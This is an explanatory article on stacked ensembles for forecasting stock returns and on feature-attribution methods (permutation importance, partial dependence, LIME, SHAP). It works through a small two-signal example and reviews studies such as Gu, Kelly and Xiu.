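# Explaining stacked machine-learning models that forecast stock returns

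## How a stacked ensemble forecasts stock returns

A stacked ensemble forecasts in two layers. In the first, several machine-learning models, called base models, each forecast the same quantity. In the second, another model, called the meta-learner, uses those forecasts as inputs to produce the final forecast. For stocks, the quantity is often a stock's return over the coming month, and the base models use data about the company, its share price and the economy.

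Explaining such a forecast means stating which of those facts produced it and how much each one raised or lowered it. In a simple regression, anyone can read this from the coefficients. In a stack, the inputs pass through several models of different kinds, and another model then combines the results. Stacked forecasts are usually explained with feature attribution, a group of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. How much these methods can explain depends on how the stack works.

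### Return forecasts and out-of-sample R²

Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared thirteen methods of forecasting US stock returns in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2018). The study was published in a journal in 2020 and is still the usual reference point. For example, *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) compares a new model against it, although the two studies use different predictors and sets of stocks.

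The target is the excess return, meaning a stock's return over the next month minus the risk-free rate, for which the Treasury-bill rate stands in. Gu and colleagues write it as a forecastable part plus a surprise:

r(i, t+1) = g(z(i, t)) + ε(i, t+1)

Here i is the stock, t is the month, z is the list of predictors available at the end of month t, and ε is the effect of news that arrives afterwards. Every model tries to approximate the function g. Because g is the same for all stocks and months, a model can use the whole history of the market to forecast a single stock's return.

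Gu and colleagues start with 94 characteristics of each stock, including its size, past-year return (momentum), volatility and ratio of book value to market value. Each month they rank all stocks on each characteristic and rescale the ranks to run from -1 to 1. They also multiply every characteristic by each of eight series that describe the economy and the market as a whole, such as the Treasury-bill rate and the market's dividend-price ratio. These products let the effect of a characteristic vary with economic conditions. The 94 characteristics, their 752 products and 74 industry indicators make 920 predictors.

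The measure of accuracy is the out-of-sample R², the share of squared return variation that a model predicts in data that played no part in its training or tuning:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

Both sums run over all stocks and months of the test period; r is the realised excess return and r̂ is the forecast. The denominator is the squared error from forecasting zero for every stock in every month. A score of 0 therefore means the model did no better than that forecast, and a negative score means it did worse.

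For individual stocks, a forecast of zero is a harder benchmark to beat than the historical average return, which many studies of the whole market use. A single stock's historical average is so noisy that it forecasts much worse than zero does, so a model can beat it and still forecast poorly. Gu and colleagues found that using the historical average as the benchmark would raise the monthly R² of every method by roughly three percentage points. For example, a regression on only three predictors has an R² of 0.16 percent against zero and 3.74 percent against the historical average.

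R² measured against a forecast of zero is small because news drives most of a stock's monthly return. A forecast can be wrong because the model is too simple, because there are too few data to estimate its parameters precisely, or because something unforeseeable happened. Better modelling can reduce only the first two kinds of error. A small R² can still be useful in practice. Suppose that monthly excess returns have a root-mean-square size of 15 percent. The forecasts of a well-calibrated model with an R² of 0.40 percent then have a typical size of √0.004 × 15, or about 0.95 percent a month. That is nearly useless for predicting one company's return next month, but across hundreds of stocks the surprises partly cancel. When Gu and colleagues combined their stock forecasts into a forecast of the S&P 500, the tree and neural-network models reached a monthly R² of between 1.08 and 1.80 percent.

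### How accurate single models are

Gu and colleagues used data on almost 30,000 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, which they split into three consecutive periods. They estimated the models' parameters on the training period, 1957–1974, and used the validation period, 1975–1986, to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty or the number of trees. They tested the models on data from 1987 to 2016. Once a year they refitted every model, lengthened the training period by a year and moved the validation period forward.

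An ordinary regression on all 920 inputs scored -3.46 percent. It had so many coefficients to estimate that it fitted noise in the training years, which made its forecasts worse. Methods that limit this overfitting did better. The elastic net, a regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero, scored above zero, as did principal components regression and partial least squares, which compress the inputs into a few weighted averages. Regression trees and neural networks scored higher still. A regression tree sorts stocks into groups by a series of splits, such as small versus large and then cheap versus expensive, and forecasts for each group the average return of its past members. A neural network passes the inputs through one or more hidden layers of simple nonlinear units. Both methods can represent interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends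 on the value of another, and Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to these interactions. A model that allowed curved effects but no interactions scored only 0.19 percent.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) uses the same setting but extends the test to December 2021, covering 420 months and about 2.86 million stock-month observations. Its scores also use a forecast of zero as the benchmark.

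| Monthly out-of-sample R², percent | Gu and colleagues, 1987–2016 | Barendse and Cheng, 1987–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, all 920 inputs | -3.46 | not run |
| Regression, three predictors | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | not run |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | not run |
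| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Neural network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Neural network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Neural network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The network with one hidden layer kept its score. The deeper networks, which had led the original table, fell below the three-predictor regression, and the elastic net nearly tripled its score. Five more years of data cannot be the only cause, because Barendse and Cheng also changed the penalty on the networks' weights, averaged three networks per forecast, and replaced the original elastic net's loss, which gives less weight to extreme returns, with plain squared error. The table does not separate the effects of these changes, but it shows that a ranking of models can depend on choices most readers would consider technical details. The original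 significance tests had already given some reason for caution about the ranking, because the neural networks beat the linear models but their lead over the trees was within the range of chance.

A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), also concludes that fairly shallow networks can suit noisy financial data better than deep ones. It also warns that predictors can weaken. McLean and Pontiff found in 2016 that the returns linked to a predictor fall after the end of the sample in which researchers discovered it, and fall further after publication. Some of the original pattern was probably chance, and investors who trade on the rest reduce it.

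### Averaging, bagging and boosting

If no model is reliably best, a forecaster can combine several. Many of the models in the table are combinations already.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, draws many random samples from the training data with replacement, grows a tree on each and averages the trees' forecasts. A single deep tree is very sensitive to small changes in the data, and averaging makes the forecast more stable. But if firm size is the strongest predictor, most of the trees will split on it first and make similar mistakes. A random forest therefore considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split, which makes the trees less alike.

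Boosting builds its trees in sequence. The first tree is very small and makes a crude forecast. The next small tree fits the remaining errors, and the procedure adds a scaled-down version of its output to the forecast. This step can repeat hundreds of times, and the validation data determine when to stop.

Neural networks need averaging for a different reason. Training starts from random weights and uses random batches of data, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Gu and colleagues trained each network from several random starting points, or seeds, and averaged the forecasts.

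The arithmetic of averaging is the same as that of a diversified portfolio, a parallel that Li (2026), in *Diversification Across Predictors*, works out in detail. If N models have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the average has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. With a correlation of 0.05, about twenty models achieve most of the possible reduction in variance. With a correlation of 0.9, no number of models can remove more than a tenth of the variance. Combining models therefore helps more when they fail in different ways, and Li argues that models of the same family tend to fail in similar ways. Linear models all miss the same nonlinear patterns, and flexible networks all tend to fit noise.

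Li tested the idea on the daily returns of stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, using 158 predictors built from prices and trading volumes. The ensemble averages the forecasts of 50 models of six types, each trained on its own random sample of the data and half of the predictors. In the test years 2017–2020, the rank correlation between its forecasts and the realised returns was 0.060. Fifty neural networks alone reached 0.055 and fifty linear models 0.051, so mixing model types helped. A well-tuned set of boosted trees reached 0.059, and the ensemble's lead over it was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

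In one of Li's illustrations, combining thirty models with uncorrelated errors would produce a far larger gain, raising R² from 2 percent to about 38 percent. That calculation can hold only for noise that the models themselves add. News that moves next month's return adds the same error to every forecast, so averaging the forecasts doesn't reduce it. This is why even a well-built ensemble of return forecasts has an R² of a fraction of one percent.

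### Stacking

An average gives every model the same weight. Stacking estimates the weights from data. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992 under the name stacked generalization, and engineers and marketers use it as much as financial researchers do. The usual recipe appears in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026), which forecasts when jet engines will wear out:

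1. Split the training data into five parts, or folds. Train each base model on four of them and let it forecast the fifth. Repeat until every fold has forecasts from models that did not train on it.
2. Put these forecasts into a new table, with one column for each base model and the true outcome beside them.
3. Train the meta-learner on this table.
4. Train each base model once more, now on all the training data. For a new case, compute the base models' forecasts and pass them to the meta-learner.

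The meta-learner is fitted on forecasts for held-out folds because a base model's accuracy on its training data can overstate its accuracy on new data. For example, a tree deep enough to memorise its training data will forecast those data perfectly. A meta-learner fitted on those forecasts would give the tree all the weight, even though it might be the worst model in the set on new data.

A small example, which will return throughout, makes the structure concrete. Two signals describe each stock: momentum m and volatility v, both scaled from -1 (lowest in the market) to 1 (highest). There are two base models, and their forecasts are in percent a month:

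Model A: 0.6m − 0.2v

Model B: 0.4m + 0.8mv

Model A is linear, and its forecasts are higher for stocks that have risen and lower for volatile ones. Model B includes an interaction between momentum and volatility, so momentum has a stronger effect when volatility is high and the opposite effect when volatility is very low. For a stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, a strong recent winner with above-average volatility, Model A forecasts 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 percent and Model B forecasts 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 percent. A meta-learner that weights them equally forecasts 0.65 percent.

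Equal weights are a simplification here, but they are also a serious alternative to estimated weights in practice. Suppose the meta-learner forecasts the return r as wA + (1 − w)B, where A and B are the two models' forecasts. Estimating w by least squares means regressing B's error, r − B, on the disagreement between the models, A − B. The standard error of w is roughly the volatility of returns divided by the product of the typical disagreement and the square root of the number of months. For a market index with a monthly volatility of 4.5 percent, two models that typically differ by half a percentage point, and twelve years of data, the standard error is 4.5 / (0.5 × √144) = 0.75. If the true weight is one half, estimates of 0 and 1 are both within one standard error of it, so neither would be unusual.

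A panel of thousands of stocks provides more information, but less than the number of observations suggests, because stocks move together. Barendse and Cheng make the related point that, for forecasting models in general, pooling many stocks does not necessarily make estimation error negligible.

Results for the US market return fit this arithmetic. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) combined 20 one-predictor models over the 312 months from January 1996 to December 2021 and found that equal weights compared well with more elaborate schemes, though unequal weights may do better with fewer models or longer samples. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes equal weighting as especially robust when the models are about equally accurate or when it is unclear which ones are good. Li chose equal weights for the same reason. Forecasters who do estimate weights can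 limit the damage by using a simple meta-learner. *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles* (2026) cites advice to keep the meta-learner simple when there are few base models, and a return stack may have only two or five.

### Time order and leakage

The five-fold recipe ignores dates, so it needs changing before it can be used to forecast returns. A model that forecasts the fold containing 1990 might have trained on data from 1991 to 2016, which no investor had in 1990. This is an example of leakage, in which information from the future, or from the answers, reaches a model during training and makes its test results better than it could achieve in real use. Gu and colleagues avoided cross-validation to keep the data in temporal order.

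Random folds cause another problem when the data cover many stocks. If half of the stocks for October 1987 are in the training folds and half are in the held-out fold, a flexible model can learn from the first half that nearly all stocks crashed that month. The economy-wide predictors have the same values for every stock in a given month, so they identify the month almost as well as a date would, and the model can use them to predict a crash for the held-out stocks.

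The remedy is to train the base models only on data from before the period they forecast. Gu and colleagues did not build a stack, but their calendar can illustrate the procedure. The base models would train on 1957–1974 and forecast 1975, then train on 1957–1975 and forecast 1976, and so on up to 1986. The meta-learner would train on these twelve years of forecasts, paired with the returns that followed. At the end of 1986, the base models would train on all the data to date, and the meta-learner would combine their forecasts for 1987. The whole procedure would then move forward one year at a time. Refitting lets the stack respond when a predictor loses predictive power, but it also means that both layers keep changing.

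The dates of the predictors also matter, because investors do not see a company's December accounts until later. Gu and colleagues therefore lag annual data by at least six months and quarterly data by at least four. Tuning can also leak information, though less severely. If the researcher picks the base models' settings because they work well on 1975–1986, the forecasts for those years overstate the models' accuracy, and a meta-learner trained on those forecasts inherits the bias.

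Some forecasters preprocess a price series by decomposing it into slow and fast components, then forecast each component separately. If they decompose the whole series at once, the values for any given day already reflect later prices, which is easy to overlook. *Machine learning models and ensemble methods for stock index return forecasting* (Bielskis and Belovas, 2026) discusses work on metal prices by Choi and colleagues, who showed that the reported accuracy of many published decomposition methods may be too high for this reason.

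### What published stacks have achieved

Researchers argued for combining forecasts of the market return before machine learning became popular in finance. Welch and Goyal had found that forecasts based on economic variables that seem to explain past market returns do not consistently beat the historical average on new data. In *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou attributed this failure to uncertainty about the right model and instability over time. They found that combining the individual forecasts beat the historical average consistently across periods.

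Zhao and Cheng (2022), in *Stock return prediction*, replaced the simple combination with a stack. They used a meta-learner with a simple structure to combine linear and nonlinear base models, and forecast the excess return of the whole US market. The stack beat the historical average, a simple combination of forecasts, and several more refined ways of combining or selecting models, including Mallows model averaging, complete subset regression and a combination method built on the elastic net. Its out-of-sample gains were largest during extreme market falls.

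This is the best evidence that estimated weights can be worth using to forecast returns, but it has two limits. The main benchmark is the historical average, which is sensible for an index but means the results cannot be compared with the R² figures for single stocks above. The gain is also concentrated in extreme falls, which are rare, so it comes from a handful of episodes even in a long sample.

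Stacks from 2025 and 2026 often use weaker tests. Bielskis and Belovas forecast five stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the German DAX, one day ahead. Their five base models are two recurrent neural networks, a transformer, a plain feed-forward network and boosted trees, all using only past closing prices. They weighted every combination of two or more models in four ways: equally, by least squares, by an elastic net, and by a penalised regression that also uses squares and products of the forecasts. They fitted the weights on a validation period and kept them fixed for the test.

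Every method achieved an R² of about 98.8 percent. This figure is for the level of the index, so it isn't comparable with the 0.40 percent. Yesterday's closing price is already an excellent forecast of today's. If the standard deviation of an index's level over the test period is ten times that of its daily changes, a forecast of no change has an R² of 99 percent. The same forecast has an R² of zero when measured against the zero-return benchmark. Across all their runs, Bielskis and Belovas found a correlation of 0.07 between R² and the total return from trading on the forecasts, and they warn readers against relying on accuracy statistics of this kind.

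Trading returns varied widely with the method used to weight the base models. Averaged over all combinations and indices, elastic-net weights earned a total return of 31.75 percent, equal weights 15.01 percent, least-squares weights 5.81 percent and the more elaborate regression -0.46 percent. Buying and holding the index would have earned 35.43 percent on average. On the British FTSE 100, three elastic-net stacks with no base model common to all three have identical errors, numbers of trades and returns. Most likely, the penalty shrank every weight to zero and left only a constant, so these stacks forecast the same small gain every day and stayed invested. The returns may also be affected by leakage, because the article describes the trading thresholds in one place as set on validation data and in another as estimated over the full test period. If the thresholds did come from the test period,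 the returns are too favourable.

*Leveraging hybrid ensemble models in stock market prediction* (Kayit and Ismail, 2025) also reports errors on prices. Across six international indices, its stacked ensemble has a mean absolute error of 0.0332, compared with 0.0347 for a voting ensemble of the same models. This small difference is little evidence of skill at forecasting returns, because any forecast close to the last price has a low error on this scale.

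Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic stacking ensemble learning with investor knowledge representations*, forecast whether an index will rise or fall each day, which avoids the problem with price levels. Separate neural networks process the histories of foreign indices, the indices of Chinese industries, and financial news. Candidate meta-learners take the networks' output as input, and the system selects the best candidate for each time window. Its accuracy exceeded that of the best competing model by 1.42 percent on the Shanghai index and by almost 8 percent on two others. All three indices are Chinese and share much of their daily news, so they amount to fewer than three independent tests. A forecast of direction also does not estimate the size of the return.

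Gu and colleagues used single models to forecast thousands of separate stocks, but none of these stacks forecasts that many. There is less evidence for stacking at that scale than one might expect from the method's popularity.

### Where the opacity enters

The survey *Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (2023) notes that combining several models can make a forecast hard to interpret. The difficulty begins with the base models. In the example, model A is transparent and model B nearly so, but a stack may contain a boosted ensemble of several hundred trees, an average of neural networks, or both. Neither has a short formula that a person could read.

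The second layer adds another difficulty. In the basic design, the meta-learner receives only the forecasts of the first-layer models. Its weights show how much it relies on model A and model B, but not how much the final forecast depends on momentum or volatility. Different stocks can even produce identical inputs. Model A forecasts -0.2 percent and model B forecasts 0 percent both for a stock with m = 0 and v = 1 and for a stock with m = -0.5 and v = -0.5. With equal weights, both stocks receive a final forecast of -0.1 percent, the first because it is very volatile and the second because its weak momentum outweighs the benefit of its low volatility. These reasons can be found only in the first layer, because the meta-learner's inputs do not preserve them.

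A stock's forecast can also change when the ensemble is refit, because each refit can alter the base models, the weights or, in a design like that of Gao and colleagues, the meta-learner. If the annual refit moves the weights in the example from one half each to 0.8 on model A and 0.2 on model B, the forecast for the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5 falls from 0.65 percent to 0.56 percent, although its momentum and volatility have not changed.

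## How feature attribution works and what it finds in return models

Feature attribution methods change the inputs of a finished model, record the effect on its forecasts or accuracy, and turn the result into one number for each predictor. Some methods describe the model as a whole, across all stocks and months, and others explain the forecast for a single stock. This section uses Model B from the example, 0.4m + 0.8mv, because it is small enough to check every result by hand.

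### Zeroing, shuffling and derivatives

One way to measure a predictor's importance is to remove it and see how much accuracy the model loses. Gu and colleagues set a predictor to zero for every stock and month, leave the fitted model unchanged, and compute the fall in R². Each characteristic is rescaled to have a median of zero, so this gives every stock the median value of that characteristic.

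Suppose that Model B describes expected returns correctly, and that momentum and volatility are independent and spread evenly between -1 and 1. The average squared forecast is then 0.124, of which 0.4m contributes 0.053 and 0.8mv contributes 0.071. Setting volatility to zero removes the second term and 57 percent of the model's R². Setting momentum to zero removes both terms and all of the R². The losses add to 157 percent because both include the interaction term. Researchers often rescale such losses to sum to one, which here gives momentum 64 percent of the importance and volatility 36 percent.

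Permutation importance instead shuffles one predictor's values among the observations at random and measures the loss of accuracy. In Model B, shuffling volatility reduces R² by 114 percent, twice as much as zeroing it, and leaves the model less accurate than a forecast of zero. Zeroing volatility removes its effect on the forecasts, whereas shuffling makes each forecast depend on some other stock's volatility. Importance scores from the two methods are therefore comparable only after rescaling, and sometimes rescaling is not enough.

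Gu and colleagues also measure how steeply the forecast responds to each predictor. They take the partial derivative of the forecast g with respect to predictor j, square it so that positive and negative slopes do not cancel, and add up the squares over the training sample:

SSD(j) = Σ (∂g/∂z(j))²

The slope of Model B is 0.4 + 0.8v with respect to momentum and 0.8m with respect to volatility. The averages of the squared slopes are 0.373 and 0.213, which again give momentum 64 percent and volatility 36 percent. The two measures agree exactly because both signals have the same spread and B is linear in each signal when the other is fixed. They can diverge for a model that responds sharply within a narrow range of a predictor and hardly at all elsewhere.

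A regression tree has no useful derivative, because its forecast is flat within each group of stocks and jumps at the boundaries. For random forests and boosted trees, Gu and colleagues instead use the decrease in impurity, which is how much the splits on a predictor reduce the variation of returns within the groups. They compute their importance measures on training data, so the scores show which predictors a fitted model relies on, not necessarily which ones help it forecast later returns.

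### Partial dependence and LIME

A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a predictor's average effect on the forecast, which an importance score does not. For each value on the horizontal axis, the method gives that value to every stock, keeps the other predictors at their actual values, and averages the forecasts. For Model B, the plot for momentum is a line with a slope of 0.4. The plot for volatility is flat at zero because higher volatility raises the forecast for the half of stocks with positive momentum and lowers it for the other half, and the two effects cancel. The average is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the model doesn't use volatility, when volatility accounts for more than half of the model's R².

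Gu and colleagues draw a related plot, but hold all the other predictors at their medians instead of letting them vary across stocks. In their neural network with three hidden layers, moving a company from the median size to the 20th percentile raises its expected return by about 2.4 percentage points a year. Moving it from the median volatility to the 80th percentile lowers its expected return by about 3.0 points. The elastic net shows no relation between returns and either predictor.

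Drawing a separate curve for each of several company sizes reveals interactions between size and other predictors. Among small stocks, a high return last month predicts a low return next month and vice versa, and the relationship is nearly linear. Among large stocks, this reversal occurs mainly after months with positive returns. The curves for accruals, the part of a company's earnings not received in cash, are parallel for all sizes, so the network contains no interaction between accruals and size.

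LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one forecast at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and Demirbaga and Xu (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to stock returns. The method generates artificial stocks similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the resulting forecasts. The simple model g minimises

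L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, π gives more weight to artificial stocks close to the real one, and Ω penalises complexity. The simple model is usually a linear regression with few predictors, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

The result depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user has to choose without a general rule. For a stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, a very small neighbourhood gives coefficients of 0.8 for both momentum and volatility, the slopes of Model B at that point. A neighbourhood that covers the whole market evenly gives 0.4 for momentum and 0 for volatility. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such choices in LIME heuristic and show that they can produce attributions that do not add up to the model's output.

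### The Shapley value

Zeroing has the same problem with a single forecast. Model B forecasts 0.8 percent for the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5. Setting momentum to zero lowers the forecast by 0.8 percentage points, and setting volatility to zero lowers it by 0.4. These reductions add up to 1.2 points, more than the forecast itself, because both include the interaction between momentum and volatility.

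Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among the players. For a forecasting model, the players are the predictors and the payoff is the forecast. Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to Shapley values calculated from a model's expected output when only some of its inputs are known.

Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, adapt the formula to stock returns. Let S be the set of all P predictors, and let Q be any group of them that leaves out predictor p. Let ξ(Q) be the expected forecast when only the predictors in Q are known. The Shapley value of p is

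φ(p) = Σ [ |Q|! (P − |Q| − 1)! / P! ] × [ ξ(Q ∪ {p}) − ξ(Q) ]

where the sum runs over all possible groups Q, and |Q| is the number of predictors in the group. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when p joins the group. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of Q come before p. The Shapley value is therefore p's average contribution over all the orders in which the predictors could become known.

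Two predictors can become known in only two orders. At a baseline of m = v = 0, Model B forecasts 0. If momentum becomes known first, the forecast rises to 0.4, and volatility then raises it to 0.8. If volatility becomes known first, the forecast stays at 0 because the interaction has no effect until both signals are known, and momentum then adds the full 0.8.

| Order | Momentum's contribution | Volatility's contribution |
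|---|---|---|
| Momentum, then volatility | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Volatility, then momentum | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list four properties that make these values attractive:

- Local accuracy: the values add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. Here, 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.
- Missingness: a predictor that never changes the forecast, whatever else is known, gets zero.
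- Symmetry: two predictors that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Linearity: the values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the values for each model.

Linearity and symmetry give the same answer more quickly. Model B is the sum of 0.4m and 0.8mv. For this stock, the first term equals 0.4 and involves only momentum. The second also equals 0.4, but it vanishes if either signal is zero, so each signal gets 0.2 of it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to report the interaction separately. Its SHAP interaction values would be 0.4 for momentum alone, 0 for volatility alone and 0.4 for their interaction, matching the model's two terms.

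The usual argument for preferring Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that assign one number to each predictor and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a predictor adds at least as much to every group as before, its attribution does not fall. An older method for explaining trees violates consistency because it uses only the order of the splits in the tree, which amounts to reading one row of the table instead of the average. Lundberg and colleagues show that this method can lower a predictor's attribution after a change that makes the predictor more important.

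However, the theorem takes the function ξ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem does not specify how to calculate a forecast when some of the predictors are unknown.

### Filling in absent predictors

A trained model needs a value for every input, so it can't leave one out. Training a separate model for every group of predictors would avoid the problem, but with many predictors this takes too much computation. The common solution is to keep the known predictors at the stock's own values, fill in the others many times from background data, usually the training sample, and average the forecasts. When no predictor is known, this gives the average forecast over the background data, which becomes the baseline. When predictors are correlated, it also matters whether the filled-in values are chosen to depend on the known ones.

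If momentum and volatility are uncorrelated and both average zero, background data give the same result for Model B as the baseline of m = v = 0. The explanation changes if an investor instead compares the stock with a typical low-volatility stock, with m = 0 and v = -0.5. The baseline forecast is still 0. Momentum now adds nothing if it becomes known first, because the model's two terms cancel at v = -0.5, but it adds 0.8 if it becomes known second. Volatility also adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so each signal gets 0.4.

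Both attributions are correct, even though the forecast, model and stock are the same. The values 0.6 and 0.2 explain the difference from a median stock, and 0.4 and 0.4 explain the difference from a low-volatility stock. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it states its baseline.

### Computing Shapley values

The formula requires a forecast for every possible group of predictors. The 94 stock characteristics that Gu and colleagues use form 2⁹⁴ groups, or about 2 × 10²⁸, which is too many to evaluate for a general model.

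Sampling makes Shapley values practical to estimate. The algorithm of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues refine, puts the predictors in random order. For each predictor, it keeps the stock's own values for the predictors earlier in the order and takes values for the later ones from the background data. It then computes the forecast with and without the stock's own value of that predictor. The average difference over many random orders estimates the predictor's Shapley value.

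Lundberg and Lee developed another way to estimate Shapley values, called Kernel SHAP. They showed that these values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, in which the observations are groups of predictors and very small and very large groups get the most weight. In effect, Kernel SHAP is LIME with weights derived from the theorem. It needs fewer forecasts than sampling for similar accuracy. Sampling and Kernel SHAP both work for any model, but their results vary slightly from one run to the next.

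*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) set out TreeSHAP, an algorithm that calculates Shapley values exactly for trees. Each leaf, or end point of a tree, depends only on the few predictors along the path to it. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it tracks what proportion of all possible groups of predictors of each size would reach each leaf, so one pass replaces a separate calculation for every group. Because Shapley values are linear, those of a boosted model are the sums of the values for its trees.

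The computing time for one stock grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves and D the maximum depth. For 300 trees with six leaves and a depth of three, that product is 16,200, which a computer handles almost instantly. For a medical dataset with 333 predictors and 10,745 visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work for any type of model would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they also calculated interactions. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a later, faster version of the exact calculation by Yu and colleagues, whose computing time per tree grows with L × D.

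TreeSHAP is exact only for its own way of filling in absent predictors. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains that when the algorithm reaches a split on an absent predictor, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training data that went each way. A sampling method that instead draws values from background data can therefore give different attributions for the same model, even with unlimited computing time. Lundberg and colleagues also offer an option that treats the predictors as independent.

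### An attribution is not a sensitivity

A feature's Shapley value can differ from the forecast's response to a change in that feature. Volatility has a Shapley value of 0.2 for the stock in the example, but if v rises from 0.5 to 1, the forecast rises from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. This increase of 0.4 percentage points is twice the Shapley value. The new Shapley values are 0.8 for momentum and 0.4 for volatility, so half of the increase is attributed to momentum, although the stock's momentum has not changed.

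Other stocks give more misleading results. For a stock with m = 1 and v = 0, volatility gets an attribution of zero because it equals the baseline, yet raising volatility to 0.5 would add 0.4 to the forecast. For a stock with m = 1 and v = -0.5, the Shapley values are 0.2 for momentum and -0.2 for volatility. The second value is negative because the stock's volatility is below the baseline. Higher volatility would raise the forecast, but a fund manager might infer the opposite from the negative value.

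Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near a given case. For example, the forecast might rise or fall as volatility increases slightly. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete: for every model, baseline and case, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution.
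- The method is linear in a specific sense: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor, then each predictor's attribution equals the attribution for its own function alone, measured against that predictor's own baseline distribution.
- The neighbourhood of interest, all values within a distance δ of the predictor's current value, lies inside a wider interval of possible values. The baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of the wider interval outside the neighbourhood.
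- For each of the two behaviours, the class of possible models contains every function that follows the behaviour inside the neighbourhood, whatever the other predictors are, and is continuous and linear in two pieces outside it.

Under these conditions, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing when distinguishing the two behaviours. The rule's worst-case accuracy for each behaviour is the lowest probability, across all models with that behaviour, that it identifies the behaviour correctly. The two worst-case accuracies add up to at most one, which a coin toss also achieves.

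Two models can have the same attribution at x even if one rises near x and the other falls. With a single predictor, a complete method must set the attribution to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x can give that average any value, whether f rises or falls near x.

SHAP satisfies the first two conditions, and reasonably large neural networks satisfy the last for piecewise linear behaviours. Linear models don't satisfy the last condition, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Regression trees, strictly speaking, don't satisfy it either, because they produce steps instead of slopes, but anyone can build the same kind of counterexample from steps.

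The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about a typical return model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them financial. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds constructed examples, including a regression model, in which even exact SHAP scores are misleading, so approximating the scores more accurately would not solve the problem.

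A user who wants to know how a forecast responds to volatility can change the volatility and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. They calculate that checking ten features at once for small effects, with more than 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 model evaluations if the model's slope is limited. For one predictor in a return model, only a few dozen forecasts would usually be enough to draw its response curve. Shapley values remain suitable for dividing the gap between a forecast and a baseline, which is what they were designed to do.

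### What attribution finds in return models

Gu and colleagues applied their importance measures to eleven of their models, all except the two ordinary regressions. The leading stock-level predictors fall into four groups. The first is recent price trends, including short-term reversal, momentum, changes in momentum and the momentum of the company's industry. The second is liquidity, with predictors such as company size, trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. The third is risk, mainly volatility and beta, a stock's sensitivity to movements in the whole market. The fourth is valuation ratios and accounting data. The linear models rely mainly on momentum and reversal, while the trees and neural networks use a wider range of predictors. The importance of economy-wide predictors varies more between models.

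The ranking of features depends on the forecast horizon. When Gu and colleagues forecast annual returns, price trends became somewhat less important relative to liquidity and risk. A trend over the past month is more useful for forecasting next month than all of next year.

Within each model, the correlation between the importance scores from zeroing and those from the second measure ranged from 84.0 percent for the network with one hidden layer to 97.7 percent for the random forest. For the random forest, the second measure is the decrease in impurity, since trees have no derivatives. The agreement makes it unlikely that the main results come from one particular formula, but both measures use the same fitted models and training data, so they would share any mistakes in the models.

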